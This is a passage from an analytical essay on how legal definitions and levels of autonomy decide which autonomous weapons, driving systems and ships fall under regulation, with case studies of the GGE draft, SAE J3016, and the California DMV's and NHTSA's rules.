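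That argument is less convincing for anti-vehicle mines. A mine that explodes under a truck but not under a person on foot applies a weight criterion, and one that detects the sound of a tank's engine comes close to matching a target profile. The chair did not mention mines when he explained the paragraph. A drafter who wants to exclude mines should do so by name, as the Department of Defense did.

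Phalanx is a clearer case. Under paragraph 25, a weapon stays within the characterization when people have set only the characteristics of its targets. That rules out Britain's 2018 argument that such guns detect targets within limits a controller has set, but cannot both detect and select them by their own reasoning. Phalanx also counts as lethal under the chair's statement that lethality depends on what a weapon can do, because the ship-mounted version can fire at crewed fast attack boats. Some governments might object that it mostly shoots at missiles with nobody aboard, but the chair's test doesn't depend on a weapon's usual targets.

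The missile's row may not hold for every "fire-and-forget" missile, because the term describes only what happens after launch. The crew of the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, for example, can assign it an area and a type of target instead of a particular tank. The missile then searches for armored vehicles by radar and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. In 2017, it was the only guided munition in service that Boulanin and Verbruggen credited with some autonomy in selecting targets.

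If Brimstone in this mode replaced the missile in the table, the last three answers would probably change from "no" to "yes". Britain had a missile in service that could choose which tanks to attack in the same year that it said it had no fully autonomous weapons, and that statement was true under its own definition.

The ICRC's "no" for the ordinary missile also needs some defense. The ICRC uses "select" broadly enough to include tracking, which homing missiles do, so read literally, its definition would cover most of them. The ICRC doesn't seem to want that result. ICRC (2026) called the July draft of paragraph 25 "a workable and principled definition", and the exclusion for targets that people have chosen had already been added in March.

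### Drones that lose their target and weapons with several modes

The locked-on drone falls outside all five definitions as long as it strikes what the operator marked. But if smoke hides the tank, the software might lock onto the most similar shape when the smoke clears. If that shape is a different tank or a tractor, the machine has in effect chosen the target. An engineer can prevent this by making the drone break off when it loses its lock, though an army short of drones may not want to waste one. A drafter could require this feature or count any drone that can acquire a new target by itself as autonomous.

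Weapons with several modes raise a similar problem. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, can attack by itself or under an operator's control. Azerbaijan used it to hit six Armenian targets in April 2016, reportedly with a human in the loop. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, was built to carry out every step alone. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the manufacturer added modes that involve a human. It says all current users require a person to approve each shot.

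Both weapons are autonomous under a definition based on capability, and both would also count as autonomous under the American rule for weapons with several modes. Neither was autonomous under a definition based on what happened in a particular attack.

Outsiders often can't find out which mode an army used. A United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used in Libya in 2020 had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Hayir notes that the report caused alarm about a first fully autonomous attack, but Sari points out that the panel's account doesn't establish that the drones performed every step of target selection on board.

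### The munition that searches for one target

The hardest case is the kind of weapon that prompted Brazil's objection in Geneva, one that searches for a single target. Because a person chose the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American directive and falls outside paragraph 25.

Sari gives the usual justification for this exclusion, which is that the weapon has nothing left to select if people have chosen a unique target "at a known location". But the searcher doesn't have the truck's location, so it must examine every truck it passes and reject all but one. This is very similar to what the Harpy does with radars. The main difference is that the searcher's target profile is supposed to fit only one object.

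Whether paragraph 25 covers the weapon then depends on how specific the profile is. A number plate identifies one truck, but "white, with a dented door" may fit a dozen. Even if the officer who gives the second description has a particular truck in mind, the munition can only look for trucks that match it. If its sensors could not tell the matching trucks apart, the chair's explanation would probably bring the weapon back within paragraph 25, since the machine would then be determining which truck to hit. But the owner could reply that its personnel had determined the target and the munition had hit the wrong truck by mistake.

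Under the ICRC's definition, the answer is unclear even if the target profile is perfect. The user of the searching weapon knows what it will hit but not when or where, and the ICRC is concerned about all three.

### How many real weapons the choice affects

Boulanin and Verbruggen made the most useful count of existing systems, for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2017. They found 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting:

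- 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement.
- 50 used the software to assist an operator, who decided whether to attack.
- 31 assisted an operator in the same way, but public sources didn't show whether they could also attack alone.
- 24 found targets for others to attack, and nearly all of these were unarmed.

The British and Chinese definitions would cover none of the 49, while the other three would cover most of them. The scope clause can therefore decide whether a rule applies to dozens of types of weapon or to none. The number of types has very likely grown since 2017.

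The American directive's exemptions then reduce the number of weapons that need senior approval. Most of the 49 systems defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, so they would probably qualify for an exemption if the United States owned them. Loitering munitions generally would not qualify, but SIPRI's researchers found only four in service that could find and attack targets entirely by themselves. These were the Harpy, two of its successors and another Israeli model, the Orbiter 1K.

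Counts of the countries that have these weapons also depend on the definition. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised autonomous defenses. Two years later, SIPRI's researchers counted at least 89 with automatic air defenses. It's unlikely that 59 more countries bought such weapons in two years. The second count covered "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems, which is presumably a broader definition.

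SIPRI's researchers left guided munitions out of the data, partly because surveying them would have required a separate study and partly because they doubted that most such munitions counted as autonomous, since people assign the targets. The data therefore don't show the largest effect a definition could have. By one statement they cite, 96 percent of American strikes in Syria in 2014 used precision-guided munitions. Many of these fly to fixed coordinates without searching for a target, but a definition that accidentally covered even the homing ones would apply to weapons that most air forces routinely stock. That helps to explain why governments in Geneva fought so hard over the exclusion for targets that people have chosen.

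### Software that recommends targets

Habsora and similar programs fall outside all five definitions because the definitions are about weapons, and armed forces generally use that word for things meant to kill, injure or damage. Sari found this usage in the manuals and guidance of more than a dozen countries. The functional definitions also require the system to engage a target, and he reports that no wording put to the GGE has made engagement optional.

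The GGE briefly considered broader wording. Its August 2024 draft covered a system that could identify, select and engage a target "or support the accomplishment of these tasks". That clause might have covered recommendation software, which supports identification and selection. The chair's next draft, in November, omitted those words.

The exclusion depends on a person standing between the software and the weapon. A weapon system includes the sensors, computers and links that the weapon needs to work. If an army connected the software to a group of armed drones and let it send them to attack without human approval, the combined system would identify, select and engage targets, and so fall within paragraph 25. Sari classes Lattice, a program from the American company Anduril, as decision support, but the company advertises that it connects thousands of sensors and "effectors", a term that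 includes weapons. Whether such a program is part of an autonomous weapon could depend on one setting, which determines whether a person must approve each attack.

The argument for leaving the software out is that a person can still refuse to act on its output. That person can change the outcome, though not always for the better. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly showed that an aircraft was climbing and using a civilian frequency. The crew mistook the aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacking warplane and shot it down. The crew made the decision, and classifying Aegis as an autonomous weapon would not have prevented it.

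Critics reply that the person's role may be only nominal, yet even that role is enough to keep the system out of every definition. The broad meaning of "select" that Sari prefers would help cover armed drones but not Habsora, because Habsora doesn't engage anything.

Yasmin Afina, a researcher whom Sari cites, goes further and argues that the focus on lethal autonomous weapons is too narrow, because other uses of AI in targeting raise as many legal questions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) has also urged states to keep the characterization broad so that it addresses the dangers of increasing autonomy.

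The critics are right about the danger, but calling the software a weapon would be a poor remedy. Many of the duties proposed for autonomous weapons, such as limits on the area they search and how long they operate, make little sense for a program at a headquarters. More useful duties would include a minimum time for examining each suggestion, access to the intelligence behind it and a record of how often the program has been wrong. A separate rule with its own scope clause could apply these duties to any software that proposes people or objects for attack.

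## Grading autonomy in levels instead of drawing one line

Each weapon definition so far either covers a system or leaves it out, so one boundary decides whether a system is regulated. Software such as Habsora, which only recommends targets, falls outside it, and no duties apply. A scale of levels grades how a human and a machine share a task, so a legislator can attach light duties to low levels and heavy duties to high ones.

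### Ten ways to share a decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles, and especially their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. Their report contains a scale that engineers have copied and adapted ever since:

1. The human does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out.
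2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human early enough to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
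8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report.

This scale includes Habsora, at about Level 3. The Super aEgis II sentry gun belongs at Level 5 in the mode its users choose, because it waits for approval. Phalanx in automatic mode fires unless a sailor stops it. That would be Level 6 if the sailor has enough warning to step in, but Level 7 is more accurate if a missile leaves only a second or two.

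The scale mixes several questions. The steps up to Level 4 concern who proposes an action, Levels 5 and 6 concern who makes the final decision, and the levels from 7 up mostly concern who finds out afterwards. A regulator may care a lot about the step from 5 to 6, where human approval is no longer needed, and very little about the step from 8 to 9.

It also treats the job as a single thing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead split the job into four functions in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and gave each function its own level. The functions are acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. For instance, a drone might gather and sort pictures without help while a person makes every choice about what to do with them.

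### The terms of the driving standard

The best-known scale is for road vehicles. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014 as J3016. SAE wrote the 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, with ISO. It has six levels, from 0 to 5, which depend on four concepts.

The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what appears there, planning maneuvers, and signaling to other people. It excludes choosing the destination or departure time, so a car can perform the whole task without choosing where it goes.

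*Object and event detection and response* is the watching and reacting part of the driving task. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road, realizes that a child may follow, and brakes does all of it, while a cruise control that slows down behind a truck does a little of it.

The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it was built for. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system may drive well but be unable to stop driving safely when it can't continue.

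The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as highway driving in dry weather below a certain speed.

The standard covers only systems that perform some of the driving task on a *sustained* basis. Automatic emergency braking therefore doesn't raise a car above Level 0, even though it briefly brakes without the driver. SAE International reasons that a brief intervention doesn't change the driver's role. That makes sense for a scale of driving roles, but a law that applied only from Level 1 up would not cover an emergency braking system that brakes hard for no reason in fast traffic.

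### Placing a feature at a level

Five questions about a feature's design are enough to determine its level. The table shows the answers for a highway-assist feature, which steers within the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, and for a driverless taxi that serves a city center.

| Question | If no | Highway assist | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it steer or control speed on a sustained basis? | Level 0 | Yes | Yes |
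| Does it do both at once? | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it also do all the detecting and responding? | Level 2 | No | Yes |
| Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? | Level 3 | | Yes |
| Can it drive in all conditions that a human driver could manage? | Level 4 (if yes, Level 5) | | No |
| **Result** | | **Level 2** | **Level 4** |

The highway feature stops at the third question. It reacts to the car ahead, but its maker expects the driver to notice the ladder lying in the lane. The driver has to supervise the whole time and take over at once when necessary.

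Suppose the maker improves the feature so that, in traffic jams, it handles everything on the road and gives a timely warning when it needs help. The feature becomes Level 3 when the maker tells drivers they may stop watching as long as they can respond to the warning. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the warning, and the person who takes over becomes the driver again. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves if there is a clear shoulder. They stay at Level 3 because a Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop whenever it needs to.

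The taxi gets through four questions. If a part fails, the taxi turns on its hazard lights, steers to the shoulder, parks and calls for help, and nobody inside has to do anything. It is not Level 5 because it can't leave the city center. Even a Level 5 car does not have to drive through a blizzard that no human driver could manage.

The taxi's level depends partly on what its remote staff do, although a pedestrian would see the same empty car in every case. If they only advise the car when it can't get past a blocked street, it stays at Level 4. If the design relies on them to take over the driving when the system fails, the taxi is at Level 3, a possibility that SAE International added for dedicated driverless vehicles in 2021. If one of them steers it for the whole trip, it may be at Level 0.

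A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the vehicle, so calling a vehicle "a Level 4 car" can be misleading for most of a trip. For example, a commuter might drive onto the highway at Level 0, sit through a traffic jam at Level 3, and get out at the office while the car parks itself at Level 4.

### A level that the manufacturer sets

SAE International lets the manufacturer set a feature's level, operational design domain and proper use. The design and instructions determine the human's role, regardless of what happens on the road. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 2 feature is still the driver. A taxi designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 even if it keeps hitting parked cars.

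The answers to the classifying questions therefore "cannot be empirically derived". A test engineer can measure how often a car fails to detect a pedestrian, but cannot learn from test drives whether its maker expects somebody to be watching.

One advantage of classifying by design is that Schuett's driverless car that fails to recognize pedestrians stays within J3016, because its maker designed it to recognize them. The person in the seat also needs to know what the car was designed to do. Even if the car could probably handle the next ten miles alone, that doesn't help a driver who doesn't know whether to rely on it.

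The disadvantage is that a car's maker chooses its level and has the most to gain from that choice. Suppose two companies sell cars that drive equally well, but one tells owners to watch the road and the other tells them they needn't. The first car would be at Level 2 and the second at Level 3, so legal duties that begin at Level 3 would apply only to the second. A car regulator, unlike the rival governments in the GGE, can demand the maker's documents and punish false statements if a law gives it that power, which J3016 doesn't.

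The level is also a poor guide to a system's ability or danger. A shuttle that circles a corporate campus at walking pace and a taxi that crosses a busy city can both be Level 4. A Level 2 car on a highway may handle far more than the shuttle does, at speeds where a crash can be fatal. To judge how risky a feature is, a regulator needs its operational design domain and test results, which the level doesn't include.

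SAE International hopes its levels of driving automation will help answer "questions of scope" in laws, but calls them "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". The September 2026 revision of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* adds that the document "is not a safety standard".

The revision also replaces the short labels. Level 2 used to be "partial driving automation", which a car buyer could easily take to mean the car drives itself part of the time. The new label is "Driver support for steering AND speed, with continual driver supervision necessary", followed by a reminder that the driver must step in when needed. SAE International warns that these labels are not the definitions, but they do state the human's role where a buyer or legislator will see it.

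### One number or several

A single scale hides the difference between the shuttle and the taxi, and one remedy is to use several scales. In the 2000s a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It rates a robot on three axes: how complex its mission is, how difficult its surroundings are, and how independent it is of human help.

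Grading the difficulty of a machine's task and surroundings, as well as its independence, describes the machine better. A robot lawnmower in a fenced garden needs almost no help, but its task and surroundings are easy. A robot searching a collapsed building may need constant help, but its task and surroundings are much harder. Under J3016's approach, which is based mainly on what is left for the human to do, the mower would rank far higher.

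The three ratings are hard to combine into a single answer. Suppose that, out of ten, the mower gets 1 for its mission, 2 for its surroundings and 9 for independence, while the search robot gets 4, 7 and 1. Both average 4, but it's hard to think of a rule that should treat them alike. A legislator could instead set a threshold on each axis, but would then have to defend three boundaries instead of one. Difficulty is also much harder to rate consistently than whether a human has to watch. ALFUS works better for engineers comparing robots or buyers writing specifications than for legislators defining a rule's scope.

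### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, wanted to get rid of levels. Its task force reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and concluded in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that they did not help designers much and were even counterproductive.

Part of the task force's complaint was that the armed services had turned Sheridan's levels into a development plan, in which a vehicle moves up a level as its software improves. Sheridan had meant the levels as a vocabulary for describing how a human and a computer are interacting at a given time. The task force also said the services had spent a good deal of time and money on competing definitions.

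The task force's main argument was that a military system is rarely at one level. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people and computers can divide each one differently. A drone may hold its course without help while its software suggests things to look at and a person alone decides whether to fire. These three functions are roughly at Levels 7, 3 and 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Averaging the levels would hide who decides to fire, which matters most.

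The task force also thought that levels made designers concentrate on the machine and neglect the people working with it. The result was "brittle" systems, which work well in expected conditions but need many extra staff in others. The task force reported that 170 people might support a single drone patrol, and that the volume of data from Predator drones had increased the number of analysts needed by 30 percent, though only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot.

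These figures show that "unmanned" aircraft need many people, but they are weak evidence against grading autonomy in levels. The task force linked the staffing problem to a jump in demand, from an expected 20 patrols to 85 around the clock. Commanders would have needed more crews and analysts to meet that demand, whatever vocabulary the designers had used.

In place of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers look at each system in three ways:

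- *By user.* A vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions, and a computer can help with each.
- *By phase.* The division of work may change between take-off, the main part of the mission and the return.
- *By trade-off.* More automation has costs. Software that follows a plan very efficiently, for example, may fail to notice that the plan no longer fits the situation.

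The Pentagon seems to have accepted some of this. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing at a defense-industry conference, began with the task force's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework. The directive on autonomous weapons appeared four months after the task force's report. It also has no numbered levels, and sorts weapons only by how they select and engage targets.

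The three-part framework could not replace that sorting, though. An official has to decide whether a particular weapon needs senior approval, and none of the three views gives a yes or no answer. The task force was advising people who build and buy systems, and a designer can spend months weighing efficiency against adaptability. Its criticism of levels as a development plan is convincing, but it applies much less to levels as a way of assigning duties.

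### How the ship code does without degrees

Shipping offers a test of whether a regulator can manage without a scale. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been working on autonomous ships since 2018, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) recounts. To review its existing rules, it used four degrees of autonomy:

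1. The ship automates some processes, with seafarers on board who can take control.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, with nobody on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes the decisions by itself.

The same ship can be degree two or degree three, because the only difference is whether a crew is on board. A ship that makes its own decisions while its crew sleeps could be classed as degree one or degree four.

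In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for these ships, printed in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code's definitions use "modes of operation" instead of numbered degrees. The modes separate two questions that the degrees had mixed: whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are on board. One ship can use several modes during a voyage, perhaps crossing the ocean autonomously and entering port under remote control.

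The scope clause covers cargo ships with systems that enable autonomous or remote operation, but only when the government responsible for the ship finds that following the other rules is "impracticable or insufficient". This condition lets governments leave out ships that only have an ordinary autopilot. An autopilot comes close to the code's definition of "autonomous" because it determines how to move the rudder without human intervention, but existing rules already deal with autopilots, so a government has no need to apply the code to them. The condition also means that two governments may treat identical ships differently.

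The IMO also defines "autonomous" equipment as equipment "designed and verified" to determine its actions without human intervention under specified conditions. SAE International's definition covers only design. Requiring verification means that a shipbuilder's claim of autonomy isn't enough, but in theory it also creates a loophole. An owner who installs an untested navigation system could argue that it isn't autonomous because nobody has verified it. Like South Africa's "positively identify", the verification requirement would fit better among a rule's duties than in its definition.

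Because the code has no degrees of autonomy, it relies on documents. Each ship should have a certificate, with a record of how humans and systems divide the tasks. It also needs an "operational envelope", which describes the conditions the whole ship can handle. Each autonomous or remote system has its own operational design domain. If the docking system leaves its domain, the ship can continue as long as it is still within its envelope. If the ship leaves its envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers planned.

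This is close to what the Defense Science Board wanted, since somebody has to specify who performs each function in each kind of operation. The code took effect on July 1, 2026, so it is too early to know how well it works. It is not mandatory, but the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

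### Where levels earn their place

A short list of standard roles saves a lot of work when a rule covers millions of similar machines. A government can examine autonomous cargo ships one at a time because there are few of them and each is expensive, but it can't examine every car that way, or expect a police officer at a crash to read a record of task allocations.

J3016 also avoids the task force's most serious objections. It covers one task, driving, whereas the Pentagon's scales were meant to cover whole missions. Its levels apply to the feature in use, so a car can change level during a trip. They also depend on what the human has to do, so they take into account the person as well as the machine.

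In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, a report published by SAE International, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) make a further case for the standard. They describe how J3016 changed over the years to reflect and support what people in the field were learning. The revisions are consistent with this account. The 2021 revision mainly clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), and the 2026 revision changed the labels. But this history could also count against the standard, because if specialists needed seven years to explain the difference between Levels 3 and 4, drivers can hardly have understood it from the start.

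A regulator can attach graded duties to its own scale, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does with three levels in its AI guidance. At Level 1 the system assists a person, for example by suggesting a better route. At Level 2 it works with the person as a team and may carry out some decisions itself. At Level 3 it acts with little or no human supervision. How much evidence a developer must produce depends on the level and on how serious a failure would be. EASA wrote its detailed guidance for the two lower levels first, so developers could start work on cockpit assistants before anyone had settled what to require of an aircraft without a pilot.

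EASA's second factor, the harm a system could cause, matters as much as its level. A Level 1 system that gives a pilot the wrong altitude can cause a crash, while a Level 3 system that dims the cabin lights can't do much harm. Because EASA considers both factors, it can set stricter requirements for the altitude system, which a rule based on level alone would not do. J3016 has no such factor, so a legislator who borrows its levels has to add one. The legislator also has to decide who checks the level the manufacturer has chosen.

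## Attaching legal duties to a level of driving automation

Under J3016, the driver may stop watching the road at Level 3, so that is an obvious place for heavier duties to begin. A company whose feature is at Level 3 or above may need a permit, have to report more crashes, or become liable for how the car drives. But because the company sets the level itself, it can avoid these duties by telling drivers to keep watching.

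California passed its autonomous vehicle law in 2012, before SAE International had published its levels of driving automation. The law defines a vehicle as autonomous if it can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. Anyone who wants to test such a vehicle on public roads needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

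### Uber's test cars

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in Volvos that it had converted to drive themselves. A driver and an engineer sat in the front of each car, ready to take over. Uber had no permit and said it didn't need one, because its cars were "self-driving" but not "autonomous".

The same day, the DMV's chief counsel, Brian Soublet, sent the company a letter, which Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016) reproduces. He called the service illegal, threatened to seek an injunction, and said a permit would have made the launch lawful. To get one, a company had to show that it could pay for accidents and had trained its test drivers. It also had to report collisions and the occasions when the technology had to be switched off for safety.

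The disagreement was about what a car "can" do. The wording gave Uber some support, since a prototype that still sometimes needs a person to take over arguably can't drive without monitoring. But companies test cars because the cars aren't ready, so on Uber's reading hardly any test car would need a permit. Twenty companies already had permits, and they employed more than 480 approved test drivers to do what Uber's drivers were doing. If having a person behind the wheel exempted a car, the rules about test drivers would have applied to nobody.

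Uber's better argument was about equal treatment. Anthony Levandowski, who led the project, said the technology was already "commonplace on thousands of cars" in the Bay Area, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Defying California, Uber Won't Stop Self-Driving Cars*. He presumably meant cars like Tesla's, which steered and braked under a driver's supervision and needed no permit. The two kinds of car might have done much the same things on a given street. The difference was that Uber was trying to build a car that needed no driver, an aim the state's definition didn't mention.

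On December 16, Uber refused to stop the service (Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*, 2016). Five days later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles (CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*, 2016). Uber then ended the service, and by March it was preparing to apply for a permit (Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California*, 2017), although no court had decided what "autonomous" meant.

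### Tesla's city-driving feature

In October 2020 Tesla gave some customers a test version of City Streets, the software in its Full Self-Driving package that drives through city traffic. The DMV asked Tesla to explain, to make sure it wasn't testing without a permit. Tesla lawyer Eric Williams replied that City Streets kept the car at Level 2 and "does not make it autonomous under the DMV's definition", according to Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2*.

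In a November letter, Tesla had listed things the software could not recognize or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December, Williams added that the finished version would also stay at Level 2. Tesla did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system", according to a passage that The Deep Dive published. The company said it would seek a permit if it developed a feature at Level 3 or higher.

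This answer was correct under J3016's rules, because Tesla expected its drivers to watch the road. Tesla's list of what its software couldn't detect also helped to show that the software was exempt. The outcome is still strange, because one purpose of the permit was to make sure that test drivers were properly trained. Uber needed a permit even though it put two employees in each car, while Tesla needed none to give unfinished software to ordinary customers.

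The DMV could not easily have covered Tesla by lowering the threshold to Level 2. Millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems, and it would be unreasonable to require a test permit for every car that can stay in its lane. A narrower rule could cover any system that its maker *eventually* wants to drive without a human. But Tesla had already told the DMV that the final release would also need a driver. A rule based on intentions is hard to enforce against a company that describes modest plans to its regulator, even if it describes more ambitious ones elsewhere.

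By January 2022 the DMV was "revisiting" its view of the software after seeing videos of it in use, according to Hawkins's *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos*. But the customer version was still at Level 2 when Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* appeared in July 2026.

Tesla does accept the other label where it wants to carry passengers without a driver. In August 2026 Nevada authorized it to run up to 5,000 "fully autonomous vehicles" in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Tesla can hold both positions because levels apply to individual features rather than to a company as a whole.

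### Holding a company to its declared level

The DMV had more success with Tesla's advertising. From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system that could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Five months earlier, Tesla had told the DMV that the driver remained responsible.

An administrative law judge found the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and to sell cars for 30 days each. The California DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalties, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension began. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla avoided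 the sales suspension, according to a headline in Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026).

This remedy works because it uses the company's own classification. A regulator only has to show that the company tells customers something different from what it tells the state, not that the feature is actually at Level 3. But more than four years passed between the first of these advertisements and the decision. The remedy also corrects only what buyers read, and a driver who has watched the car handle a hundred intersections may stop paying attention whatever the feature is called.

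California has made its rules stricter for vehicles that count as autonomous. The rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 are the most significant update since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018, according to a California State Assembly hearing paper. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Since July 1, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle seems to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours.

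These duties seem reasonable for a car with nobody at the wheel, but each of them also makes Level 2 more attractive. The DMV can now demand information from manufacturers, including about "unpermitted operations", according to Inside Global Tech. This power would be useful against a company like Uber, which was testing a future driverless car in 2016, but less useful against a company whose claim to be at Level 2 is accurate.

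The rules also opened California to self-driving trucks. The Teamsters union, which thinks the rules allow too much, sued to have them repealed days before Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck-testing permits (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### A reporting rule on both sides of the line

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, ordered named companies to report crashes involving either a Level 2 system or an automated driving system, meaning Levels 3 to 5. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the driver took over at the last moment.

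NHTSA amended the order twice before issuing the current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June. The agency copied its levels from J3016 but added two phrases that would have defeated Uber's argument. A system counts as an automated driving system "regardless of the presence of a safety operator", and so does a prototype "intended to function as an Automated Driving System in its mature form". Unlike California's definition, the order's definition therefore explicitly depends on what the company is trying to build.

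The level still affects how much a company must report:

| What happened in the crash | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck took a vehicle away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
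| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle was towed. A tow alone no longer triggers a report, which slightly increases the advantage of being at Level 2. The amendment also reduced the reporting burden for vehicles above Level 2, mainly by exempting many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one. A company that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

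In 2026 a commenter asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. The agency refused, explaining in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that these reports had informed numerous investigations. It said the rules are stricter for higher levels because those systems perform the whole driving task without a driver. The order expires three years after its 2025 amendment, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require makers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

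### What a narrower order would have missed

The first crash data NHTSA published covered nine months and included 367 crashes with driver-assist systems and 130 with fully automated ones, according to WHDH, a Boston television station. If NHTSA's order had applied only to Level 3 and above, about three-quarters of these crashes would have gone unreported, including 273 involving Teslas.

The later counts come from different researchers and cover slightly different periods:

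| Period | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First data release, 2022 | 367 | 130 |
| 2025 | 1,043 for Tesla alone | 1,021 |
| From the start to mid-2026 | About 4,400 | 2,668 separate crashes on public roads |

Electrek merged NHTSA's files and counted 3,763 Tesla crashes, about 85 percent of the industry's Level 2 reports, which implies a total of roughly 4,400. For the higher levels, the 2025 figure comes from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), and the cumulative figure comes from Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), whose data run to August.

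The two columns look closer than they should because the data can include a robotaxi's scraped bumper but not a Level 2 car's. Jang found that only 319 of 2,450 crashes at the higher levels involved a deployed airbag or an injury rated minor or worse. In a comment to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) judged 78 percent of the crashes remaining in its sample to be less severe than those that human drivers typically report to police. A rule that began at Level 3 would therefore have missed a much larger share of serious crashes than the table suggests.

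None of this shows that Level 2 systems are more dangerous. There are far more of them on the road, and Tesla doesn't publish mileage figures that outsiders can check. Tesla's cars also send data to the company, whereas other carmakers may not hear about a crash unless the owner tells them, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, so Tesla's share of the reports is probably larger than its share of the crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that nobody can be sure the Level 2 data are complete (NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*).

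The wide scope also helps when companies misclassify their systems. NHTSA found that companies had sometimes filed Level 2 crashes under the higher levels, and vice versa. Under this order, the agency usually still receives a report of a serious crash, even if it is filed under the wrong level. If the order had started at Level 3, a company that wrongly classified its system as Level 2 would have filed no report.

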